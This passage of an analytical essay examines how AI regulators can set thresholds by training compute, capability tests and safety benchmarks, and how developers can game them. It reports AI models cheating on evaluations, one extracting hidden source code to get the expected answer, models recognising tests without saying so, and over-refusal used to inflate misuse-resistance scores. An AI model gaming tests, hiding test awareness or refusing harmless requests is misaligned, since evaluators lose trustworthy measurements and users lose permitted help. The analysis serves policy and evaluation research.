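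If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the limit is 10²⁵, so a company that adds 9 × 10²⁴ stays below it. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk.

The Commission made the limit proportional to the computation used to train the original model because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. A fixed limit would therefore restrict changes to large models more than changes to small ones. But under the proportional limit, a company that modifies a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ more without becoming its provider, which is over three times the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk for a new model. The rule is also unclear about successive modifications.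 If two unrelated companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30 percent, the second may have to compare its work with either the first company's version or the original.

Regulators also cannot tell what a modification does from the amount of computation it used. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, and this may take far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission has some room to respond because the one-third figure is only an indication. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

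The rule that treats all of a developer's versions as one model can also delay compliance. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Act Service Desk acknowledges that a version released today may still benefit from this delay if it comes from the same pre-training run as an older model. Until August 2027, a developer may therefore have a legal reason to keep improving an old model instead of training a new one.

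### Getting more from the same compute

Even a complete count of training compute can understate what a model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos describe several techniques that developers can use to make a model more capable with the same amount of compute, and suggest how lawmakers could adjust for each.

A developer can train a model with less compute through *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, and in other cases distillation cut compute by a factor of about ten or more. The EU guidelines do not count the compute used to train the teacher towards the student's total, so a company could train a teacher far above the 10²⁵ threshold, keep it in-house and sell a student that falls below it.

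Whether this works depends on the teacher's legal status. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product it sells. A teacher arguably fits that description, but the guidelines don't say so explicitly. Under California's law, training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer even if it never releases the teacher, although the student may not count as a frontier model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered the student directly if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million.

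Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering any student model whose teacher model was above the threshold or dividing the threshold by ten for reused models. The first option is better because it depends on a fact that a developer can document, whereas the tenfold reduction would apply equally to a student trained with 60 percent less compute and one trained with 90 percent less.

A developer can also *expand* a model by adding new parameters to one it has already trained. This saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch, according to studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected. The EU's cumulative total would include the compute used for both the old and new parts, so splitting the work between them wouldn't lower the total. But the total wouldn't include the compute that expansion saves, so Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower EU threshold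 for expanded models of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2 × 10²⁴ on cautious assumptions.

*Inference compute*, the computation a finished model uses to answer or act, is harder to deal with. A model can often do better by working through a problem at length or by producing many answers and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute on each request can replace about 100 times as much training compute. Gains then usually level off, except in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute.

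One proposal is to convert the extra computation used at inference into an equivalent amount of training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would normally use about 10¹¹ to answer a request. If its developer ran it at 10¹⁴ instead, the law would treat it as a model trained with 10²⁶. But the developer may not know how much inference the model will use before releasing it, because customers can choose how long it works on each problem and anyone who downloads it can run it however they like. The conversion rate between inference and training also varies by task. A regulator that used such a rate would be estimating capability instead of counting operations, and would lose the main advantage of measuring compute.

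Around the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos thought heavy inference might be too expensive to be a popular way around the rules. Developers have since come to use it routinely to improve their models, for commercial reasons. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari compared the EU, American and British approaches and found that none of them attached any duty to heavy inference.

### Staleness pulls the threshold both ways

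Developers can use these techniques as loopholes, but they would use most of them anyway to save money. Publishing synthetic data only to bring a model's compute count below 10²⁵ FLOP would be gaming the threshold. Distilling a model because customers want a cheaper one is ordinary engineering, even if it makes the threshold outdated.

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold becomes too high to cover models of a given capability. If the compute needed for the same performance falls by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train will take about 3.7 × 10²³ three years later. With a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, it will take about 4.6 × 10²².

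Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms are improving. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, matching the performance of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take between 6.8 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations three years later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and others, used scores on many tests and found somewhat faster progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned whether there is a single rate. They found that the largest gains since 2012 depended on the scale of training, and that small models had improved much more slowly than researchers had assumed. A regulator that divided its threshold by three every year could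 therefore be too strict with small models even if the rate was right for large ones.

Meanwhile, the same threshold becomes too low because the compute behind the leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, a threshold that starts at the level of the leading models would need to rise 64-fold in three years to stay there, from 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁶.

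Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on what the law is for. A regulator that wants to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, while one that wants to cover only the most advanced models should raise it. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, and the European Commission has confirmed that the definition doesn't refer to a fixed level. But the Act also describes systemic risk in terms of harm to public health and security, and a model doesn't become less able to cause such harm when a better one appears.

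Ansari reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. That would keep the number of regulated companies manageable. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ and knew of none above 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient would have the opposite effect, because hundreds of models were already above 10²³, too many to supervise closely. A single compute threshold therefore can't both limit the regulator's workload and track a fixed level of danger for long.

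A leading developer may train a new model with less compute than it used for the previous one for commercial reasons, so a fall in compute is not always an attempt to avoid regulation. *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, even though it is generally the more capable model. The estimate relies on outside evidence because OpenAI published neither figure. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI could gain more from additional post-training than from a larger pre-training run, but was short of time to scale up post-training. Epoch expected the growth in compute to resume with GPT-6.

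### How export controls went wrong

As computers got faster in the 1990s, the American government updated its export controls on supercomputers only by raising the speed threshold, which rose more than 400-fold in about ten years. This kept ordinary computers out of the controls but did nothing about buyers who linked cheap machines into clusters. A threshold on training compute has a similar problem when much of a model's ability comes from computation at inference.

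A threshold can also fail when a company can avoid it by reducing the feature that matters less to its customers, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800, the chips it adapted for sale in China. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it both calculated quickly and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced the A800's data exchange rate to 400 gigabytes a second and left its calculating speed unchanged, so the chip didn't need a licence.

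In 2023 the Commerce Department removed the condition on data exchange and added one based on computing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with much less computing power, to fit the new limits. In 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too. Each redesign after 2022 was a response to a published rule, so the department was dealing with gaming. A schedule of regular increases like the one for supercomputers would have made that problem worse.

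### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the non-profit laboratory Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds miss many of the ways developers improve models outside the main training run. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the older and much larger Falcon 180B. Estimated at six operations per parameter per training token, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much training compute as Falcon 180B.

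In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk but defend it as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler argue that compute suits this limited role better than the alternatives because a regulator can measure it early and outsiders can verify it.

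Their defence works well when the filter catches too many models. If 20 models cross the threshold and only five need attention, the developers of the other 15 have done some unnecessary paperwork and testing. It works less well against Hooker's examples, in which the more capable model used less compute, because later tests can't correct the filter's mistake if nobody has to run them on models below the threshold.

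The EU has at least a partial remedy, because the Commission can designate a model that the filter missed. It would first have to learn that the model was dangerous, probably from outside researchers or from the model's use after release. California's SB 53 gives regulators no equivalent power. The case for compute as a filter is therefore stronger in the EU, provided the Commission is willing to designate such models.

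The filter argument also assumes that crossing the threshold has modest consequences. If developers only had to notify a regulator when they crossed 10²⁵ operations, they would have little reason to rearrange their training. The EU also requires risk assessments and security measures above that threshold, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ therefore has more reason to argue over how its synthetic data counts toward the total.

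### Regulating the developer instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan instead proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would identify these companies by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. Financial regulators already supervise banks as institutions as well as regulating individual products.

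Regulating developers rather than individual models would remove many of the arguments about what counts as a model. Distilling a model, expanding it or using more computation to answer each query would not change whether its developer was covered. The duties could also extend to risks that don't come from any single released model, such as poor security or the internal use of unreleased systems. A small company that accidentally crossed a compute threshold would not be covered.

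One objection is that a small company might build a dangerous model, especially as training gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with risks from the most powerful systems, which a few large companies have, so they can reply that a small company will usually reach the same capabilities later, after others have found the risks. That is less reassuring if the large companies adopted expensive safeguards against those risks and the small one doesn't. A regulator might need a model-based trigger for such cases.

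Developers could also game a spending test. A company could divide its research among subsidiaries, pay a partner to do some of it, or record engineers' salaries as the cost of running existing products. Tax authorities deal with similar tricks, and a regulator could borrow some of their methods, such as adding together the spending of companies under common control. SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's revenue.

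Revenue is harder to hide than research spending, because companies usually want to show investors more of it. But a company can build powerful models before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without releasing a product. If such a company trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but would not have to publish a safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million.

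If the threshold were based on the cost of training, a fixed sum would buy more computing each year as chips became cheaper, and a developer that owns a cloud business could charge itself an artificially low price. SB 1047 addressed the pricing problem by valuing compute at average market rates when training began, but it left the developer to make the assessment. A threshold based on the number of users would catch widely used models but miss a dangerous one with few customers. Capability tests would come closest to the goal, but whether the law applied would then depend partly on the developer's skill at testing and its willingness to test thoroughly.

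## Capability tests as a regulatory threshold

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as repairing software or finding security holes, and developers can have reasons to raise or lower the score. Customers and investors like high scores. But if scoring above 50 percent on a test of hacking skill brought audits and security duties, a developer would prefer its model to score just below that threshold.

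Inflated and deflated scores call for different safeguards. A regulator needs to know how many results the developer chose from and whether the model had seen the questions to guard against inflation, and how hard the developer tried to get a high score to guard against deflation. In a test for dangerous skills, the regulator should ask for the best of many results, even though publishing only that result would be misleading in an advertisement, because anyone who finds the one setup in ten where a skill appears can use that skill.

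### Picking the best of many results

Much of the evidence on inflated scores comes from public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical method turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the ranking using two million of these contests, which covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the organisers let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for models that handle images.

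Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to measure how much luck alone can add when a company publishes its best result. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

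Companies gain more when the versions differ. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 for twenty in another, so the real trials are a better guide.

Companies that enter more versions also collect more of the visitors' requests, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, so they had a motive to find fault. The trial with identical copies is equally strong evidence regardless of who ran it.

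A regulator could still have used the Arena to separate models a hundred points apart, but not to rank models with similar scores or to set a threshold that one lucky entry could cross. Singh and colleagues recommend that the organisers publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. If a regulator at least knew how many versions a company had entered, it could estimate how much of the winning score was luck.

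### Leaked answers and faulty questions

A score can also mislead if the model has seen the answers or the questions are flawed. OpenAI found both problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers had used since 2024 to compare models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed, and found at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, faulty. Most of the faulty tasks had automatic checks that rejected working solutions for lacking something the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The faulty tasks made up about 16 percent of the full set, so a model relying on skill alone would struggle to score much above 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

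The tasks leaked because they came from public code that developers also use for training. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original solution or exact task details for at least some of the tasks. Google's model needed only a task's identification number to do so. The companies may not have trained on the tasks deliberately, because widely copied text is hard to keep out of training data.

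Faulty questions lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the two errors don't cancel out. A model that has memorized the original solution can meet requirements the question doesn't state, so it can pass checks that an equally skilled model would fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them mentioned the software release that introduced the unstated requirement. Near the top of the scale, a higher score was therefore better evidence of memorization than of skill.

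OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer set of coding tasks, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice later that year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the new set's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate panel of engineers counted 249. For 9.4 percent of all tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the checks let incomplete work pass.

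Leaks were much rarer in SWE-bench Pro, but switching to it did not solve the problem of broken tasks. Fresh questions prevent leaks, but someone still has to check them for faults. Broken tasks going from fail to pass could explain at most 34 of the 57 points gained, so coding ability probably did rise a good deal. But a legal threshold at 75 percent would have meant little, because the broken tasks could easily have determined which models crossed it.

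### One model, several scores

A model's score on even a sound test can vary widely with the *harness*, the software that presents the tasks, stores the model's notes and carries out its actions. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

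The first harness, Standard, treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The second, Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5 percent with Standard and 98.0 percent with Provider Adapter.

The Standard harness gives the right result for comparing companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from that harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. But a regulator that wants to know what Astra can do should use 99.9 percent, since a capability threshold concerns the model at its best. The regulator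 couldn't dismiss that result as too expensive to be practical, because the run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7 percent.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *50 percent time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often in these tests than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

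| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The first may be too low, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work honestly. The second leaves out several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The third credits Sol with work it didn't do and is an extreme extrapolation. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest tasks take a person about a day.

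In a milder case, Anthropic, another leading developer, found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers in a web research test by unintended routes. It blocked the leaks and reran those tasks, and the model still got eight right. Rerunning tasks avoids having to decide how to score the disputed answers. To do the same for Sol, METR would first have had to close each loophole, and the model might have found others.

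The three figures would still have been enough for some legal decisions. If a law set the threshold at four hours, Sol would exceed it under every scoring rule, even at the low end of the two intervals. If the threshold were 100 hours, the result would depend on the scoring rule, and the regulator would need other evidence. METR also looked at other test scores that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

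### Pressure to score low

When a high score on a capability test triggers regulatory duties, a developer can avoid them by testing badly. *Elicitation* is the work of drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, time and further training. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of finding a working attack each time it tries. A developer that allows one try per task will report a score of 10 percent. An attacker who makes ten independent tries, and can tell when one works, will succeed 65 percent of the time.

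ARC Prize's results show that a developer that wanted a low score for Astra could have truthfully reported 17.5 percent by choosing the Standard harness and low reasoning effort. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had understated Sol's ability. OpenAI had good reason to look for those settings because it wanted a higher score, but it would have had a reason not to look if a high score had triggered legal duties.

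A developer can also choose tasks that miss the danger. A hacking test made up of short puzzles reveals little about whether a model can sustain an attack for a week. Safeguards may also hide a model's ability. If the model fails a test because it refuses to help, the result doesn't show what someone could do with the model after removing the refusals.

Some low scores reflect a real reduction in danger. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the model's weaker performance on the most worrying cyber and biological tasks partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. A threshold that encouraged developers to do this would be working as intended, provided users couldn't easily restore the missing skills.

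*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes low scores harder to trust because models can underperform on selected tests. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found signs of awareness in 41.1 percent of its samples from Astra at high reasoning effort. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity as well as its words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that work, reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The two figures come from different tests and methods, so they don't show which model notices tests more often.

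A model can notice that it is being tested without saying so, which makes its statements an unreliable measure of its awareness. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on Anthropic's measure of stated awareness, but Anthropic acknowledged, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. In June 2026, Anthropic again described awareness as significant and not always stated, this time in Claude Mythos 5. A regulatory limit on stated awareness would therefore give developers a reason to train models not to mention it.

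Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's result. Anthropic found that recognition had only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its results. Most of these measurements come from tests of behaviour, and there is less evidence on whether awareness lowers ability scores. A tester could compare runs in which a model showed signs of awareness with the other runs. Equal scores would be reassuring, although the tasks a model recognises may also be more artificial.

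### Making a capability trigger harder to game

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the most detailed official standard for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities. The chapter is part of a Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the Code must put at least as much effort into elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model would, and must give the model tools like those it will have in use. For example, a company that expects to sell a model as a hacking assistant with access to a computer can't test it only with written questions.

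The standard is hard to check because misusers' methods improve and a developer may describe its own only briefly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the Code's standard with what eight developers had reported. It recorded practices such as setting flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in hacking tests and counting a weapons question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A regulator could go further and set minimums, for example for the number of attempts and the staff days spent improving the setup.

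The regulator should use the highest result from any legitimate setup. The developer then gains nothing by adding a weak setup, because doing so can never lower the reported score. Taking the highest result exaggerates the score slightly. If ten setups were equally good and each result had a standard error of 3 points, the best of the ten would on average be 4.6 points too high. The regulator can remove this error by using one set of tasks to find the best setup and a second set to measure its score.

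Private tasks help against both pressures because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts Chatbot Arena among the evaluators that hide part of their process, and warns that models can still adapt to the format and subjects a ranking favours. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faulty questions, so a regulator that uses private tasks should pay several independent experts to review them.

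The threshold should also be some way below the level that worries the regulator. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Suppose a score of 60 percent on a hacking test would be dangerous, and users have typically found ways to add 20 points within a year of a model's release. The threshold should then be no higher than 40. Developers who game it will aim for 39, which leaves room for a gain of about 20 points. If the threshold were 60, they would aim for 59, and some of their models would become dangerous within months.

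Use after release can check a developer's capability tests, much as a road test checks a car's laboratory results. Under the Code, developers must monitor their models on the market and give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and they can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. If outsiders get a model to do something that the developer's tests suggested it couldn't, the regulator learns that the elicitation was too weak, and by how much. It can then widen the margin for that developer's next model. This check comes too late to prevent the first mistake, but developers who expect it have less to gain from a low score because later findings will overturn it.

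### Who decides that a model has reached a level

Leading developers already have their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical, and each calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI set out before it released Astra. The model must be able either to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

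| System | What defines a level | Who decides first | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's written conditions | OpenAI | Outside testers' reports |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's capability thresholds | Anthropic | Outside testers' reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable levels that each developer defines | Developer | Report to the EU's AI Office; independent evaluators, with exemptions |

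OpenAI's conditions are descriptions, so a developer can't avoid them by losing a point or two on a test. But OpenAI itself judges how many systems count as "many", and it decided that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Anthropic also judges its own models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) covers dangerous-capability tests that the company's own policy requires, and the company interprets the results.

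OpenAI's decision about Astra shows that a developer will sometimes assign its own model a capability level that brings burdensome restrictions. The company tightened security around the model and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. But this is weak evidence of how developers would act under a law. Calling a model exceptionally capable also advertises it, and a company that wrote its own rules can rewrite them if they become too restrictive. Legal duties would remove that option and might make the publicity less attractive.

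The Code only partly removes the decision from developers. Each developer defines its own levels, which must include at least one that its model has not yet reached, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. It must justify these choices to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but the AI Act behind it is binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. With those powers, it can test a model itself when it doubts a developer's result.

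One part of the Code rewards low scores on capability tests. A developer can skip some duties, including independent external evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe" to a reference model. To qualify, the model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would raise the risk. A reference model must normally have passed a full assessment, which makes it hard to build up a large increase in capability through a chain of small exemptions. But a model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference without one, unless there are reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. Because these quick tests now determine how much scrutiny a model gets, the AI Office should choose them, or at least repeat them.

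### Late and uncertain results

By the time a model can be tested, the developer may already be using it internally, or a thief may have copied it. A regulator therefore still needs compute as a first filter for the earliest duties. The Code reduces this delay by requiring lighter tests during development, at points the developer can define by time, training compute or stage of work. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached so far. A developer that expects to reach a higher level in six months can prepare its security before a test confirms the forecast.

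A capability test can be useful to a regulator even when its score is uncertain, because often the regulator only needs to know which side of a threshold the model is on, not its exact score. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at between 75 and 350 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, yet METR could still judge the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, because even the top of the range was not alarming and other evidence supported the same conclusion.

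When a test gives a range that includes the threshold, the law has to determine whether the duties apply. If they apply only once a regulator has proved that the model is above the threshold, the developer gains from imprecise tests. If they apply unless the developer can show that the whole range is below the threshold, imprecise tests cost it money. Suppose the threshold is 20 hours and a model's true time horizon is 10 hours. Under the second rule, a test that gave a range of 5 to 40 hours would leave the developer with the duties, while a better test that gave 8 to 13 hours would free it from them. The developer would then have a reason to pay for longer tasks and to close loopholes that let the model cheat. It would also have a reason to pick tasks on which its model does consistently badly, so this rule works only if someone else chooses the tasks.

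The consequences can also depend on the strength of the evidence. If the range of estimates only just reaches the threshold, a regulator could require further tests and tighter security, then lift those requirements if the result proves wrong. Keeping a model off the market is a much more severe measure, so a regulator should want several kinds of evidence first. Estimates for Sol ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, so under a high threshold they could have justified another round of testing but not a ban.

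## Safety scores, incident counts and safety cases

Once a regulator has chosen which models to examine, it has to find out whether they are safe, which is harder than measuring their compute or capabilities. Breaking into a test network proves that a model can do it, but behaving well throughout a test doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the test may have been too weak to bring out its bad behaviour.

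A regulator can't interpret a pass on a safety test without knowing how often unsafe models also pass. Suppose the regulator thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and safe models always pass the test. If 80 percent of unsafe models also pass, a pass raises the chance that this model is safe only from 50 to 56 percent. If 10 percent of unsafe models pass, it raises the chance to 91 percent.

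It is difficult to learn how often a model causes harm when the harms are rare. If a model behaves properly in 10,000 independent trials, the regulator can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, a model handling a million requests a day would fail about 300 times a day. Real use also differs from trials. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

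### Safety scores that follow capability

Many tests that developers describe as safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues first checked this systematically in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined the results of 12 general ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the tests so that the score varied as much as possible between models. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which ranges from −100 percent (reverse order) to 100 percent (same order).

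| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text that defeats safeguards | −28.4% |
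| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, pairs of general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, so the first three benchmarks behaved like further tests of ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem. They use the word *safetywashing* for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

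A regulator that rewarded high TruthfulQA scores would encourage developers to train larger models, which tend to know more about biological weapons. It would also learn little new, because TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 83.1 percent with training compute.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, even though the developer did no separate safety work. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test with random scores would have one too. The exact figures come from models released by 2024, and Ren and colleagues recommend that developers recheck them as training methods change.

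Small choices in the design of a safety test can decide whether its scores rise with general capability. Some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, can be answered from a short passage, and others cannot. Scores on the unanswerable questions had a correlation of −37.3 percent with capability, compared with 76.8 percent for the answerable ones, which mainly test reading. BBQ's designers included the answerable questions only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had presented results on them as evidence of safety.

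The choice of formula matters too. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. For a model that always states the same confidence, one common measure, the Brier score, is

(share right − stated confidence)² + share right × share wrong,

and lower is better. A model that claims 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time has perfect calibration and a score of 0.24. One that claims 99 percent and is right 90 percent of the time is overconfident but gets a better score, about 0.10, because it makes fewer mistakes. Among chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy. A measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 20.1 percent.

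A regulator could also adjust for capability by comparing a model with others of similar ability. If such models usually score 80 on a safety test and a new one scores 82, its developer's safety work probably added about 2 points. This is a fair way to judge effort but not danger, because a small model that scores 60 when its peers score 50 still behaves worse than the model that scored 82. Developers could also improve the adjusted score by making their models look less capable.

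### Refusing more of everything

Tests of resistance to misuse had low or negative correlations with capability, so a developer can't pass them simply by training a larger model. But the developer can do well on many of them by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. A refusal rate measured only on dangerous requests doesn't show this *over-refusal*.

A hypothetical model estimates how dangerous each request is and refuses everything above a cutoff. It refuses 80 percent of dangerous requests and 1 percent of harmless requests on similar subjects. Its developer can lower the cutoff so that it refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests. If the estimates for both kinds of request follow normal distributions with the same spread, the model will then refuse about 6.4 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, it would refuse 15 more dangerous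 requests and about 5,400 more harmless ones than before.

Psychologists who study how well people detect faint signals use a measure that stays the same when only the cutoff moves:

d′ = z(share of dangerous requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. With either cutoff, d′ is about 3.17. If the developer had instead taught the model to tell the two kinds of request apart better, so that it refused 95 percent of the dangerous ones and still only 1 percent of the harmless ones, d′ would have risen to 3.97.

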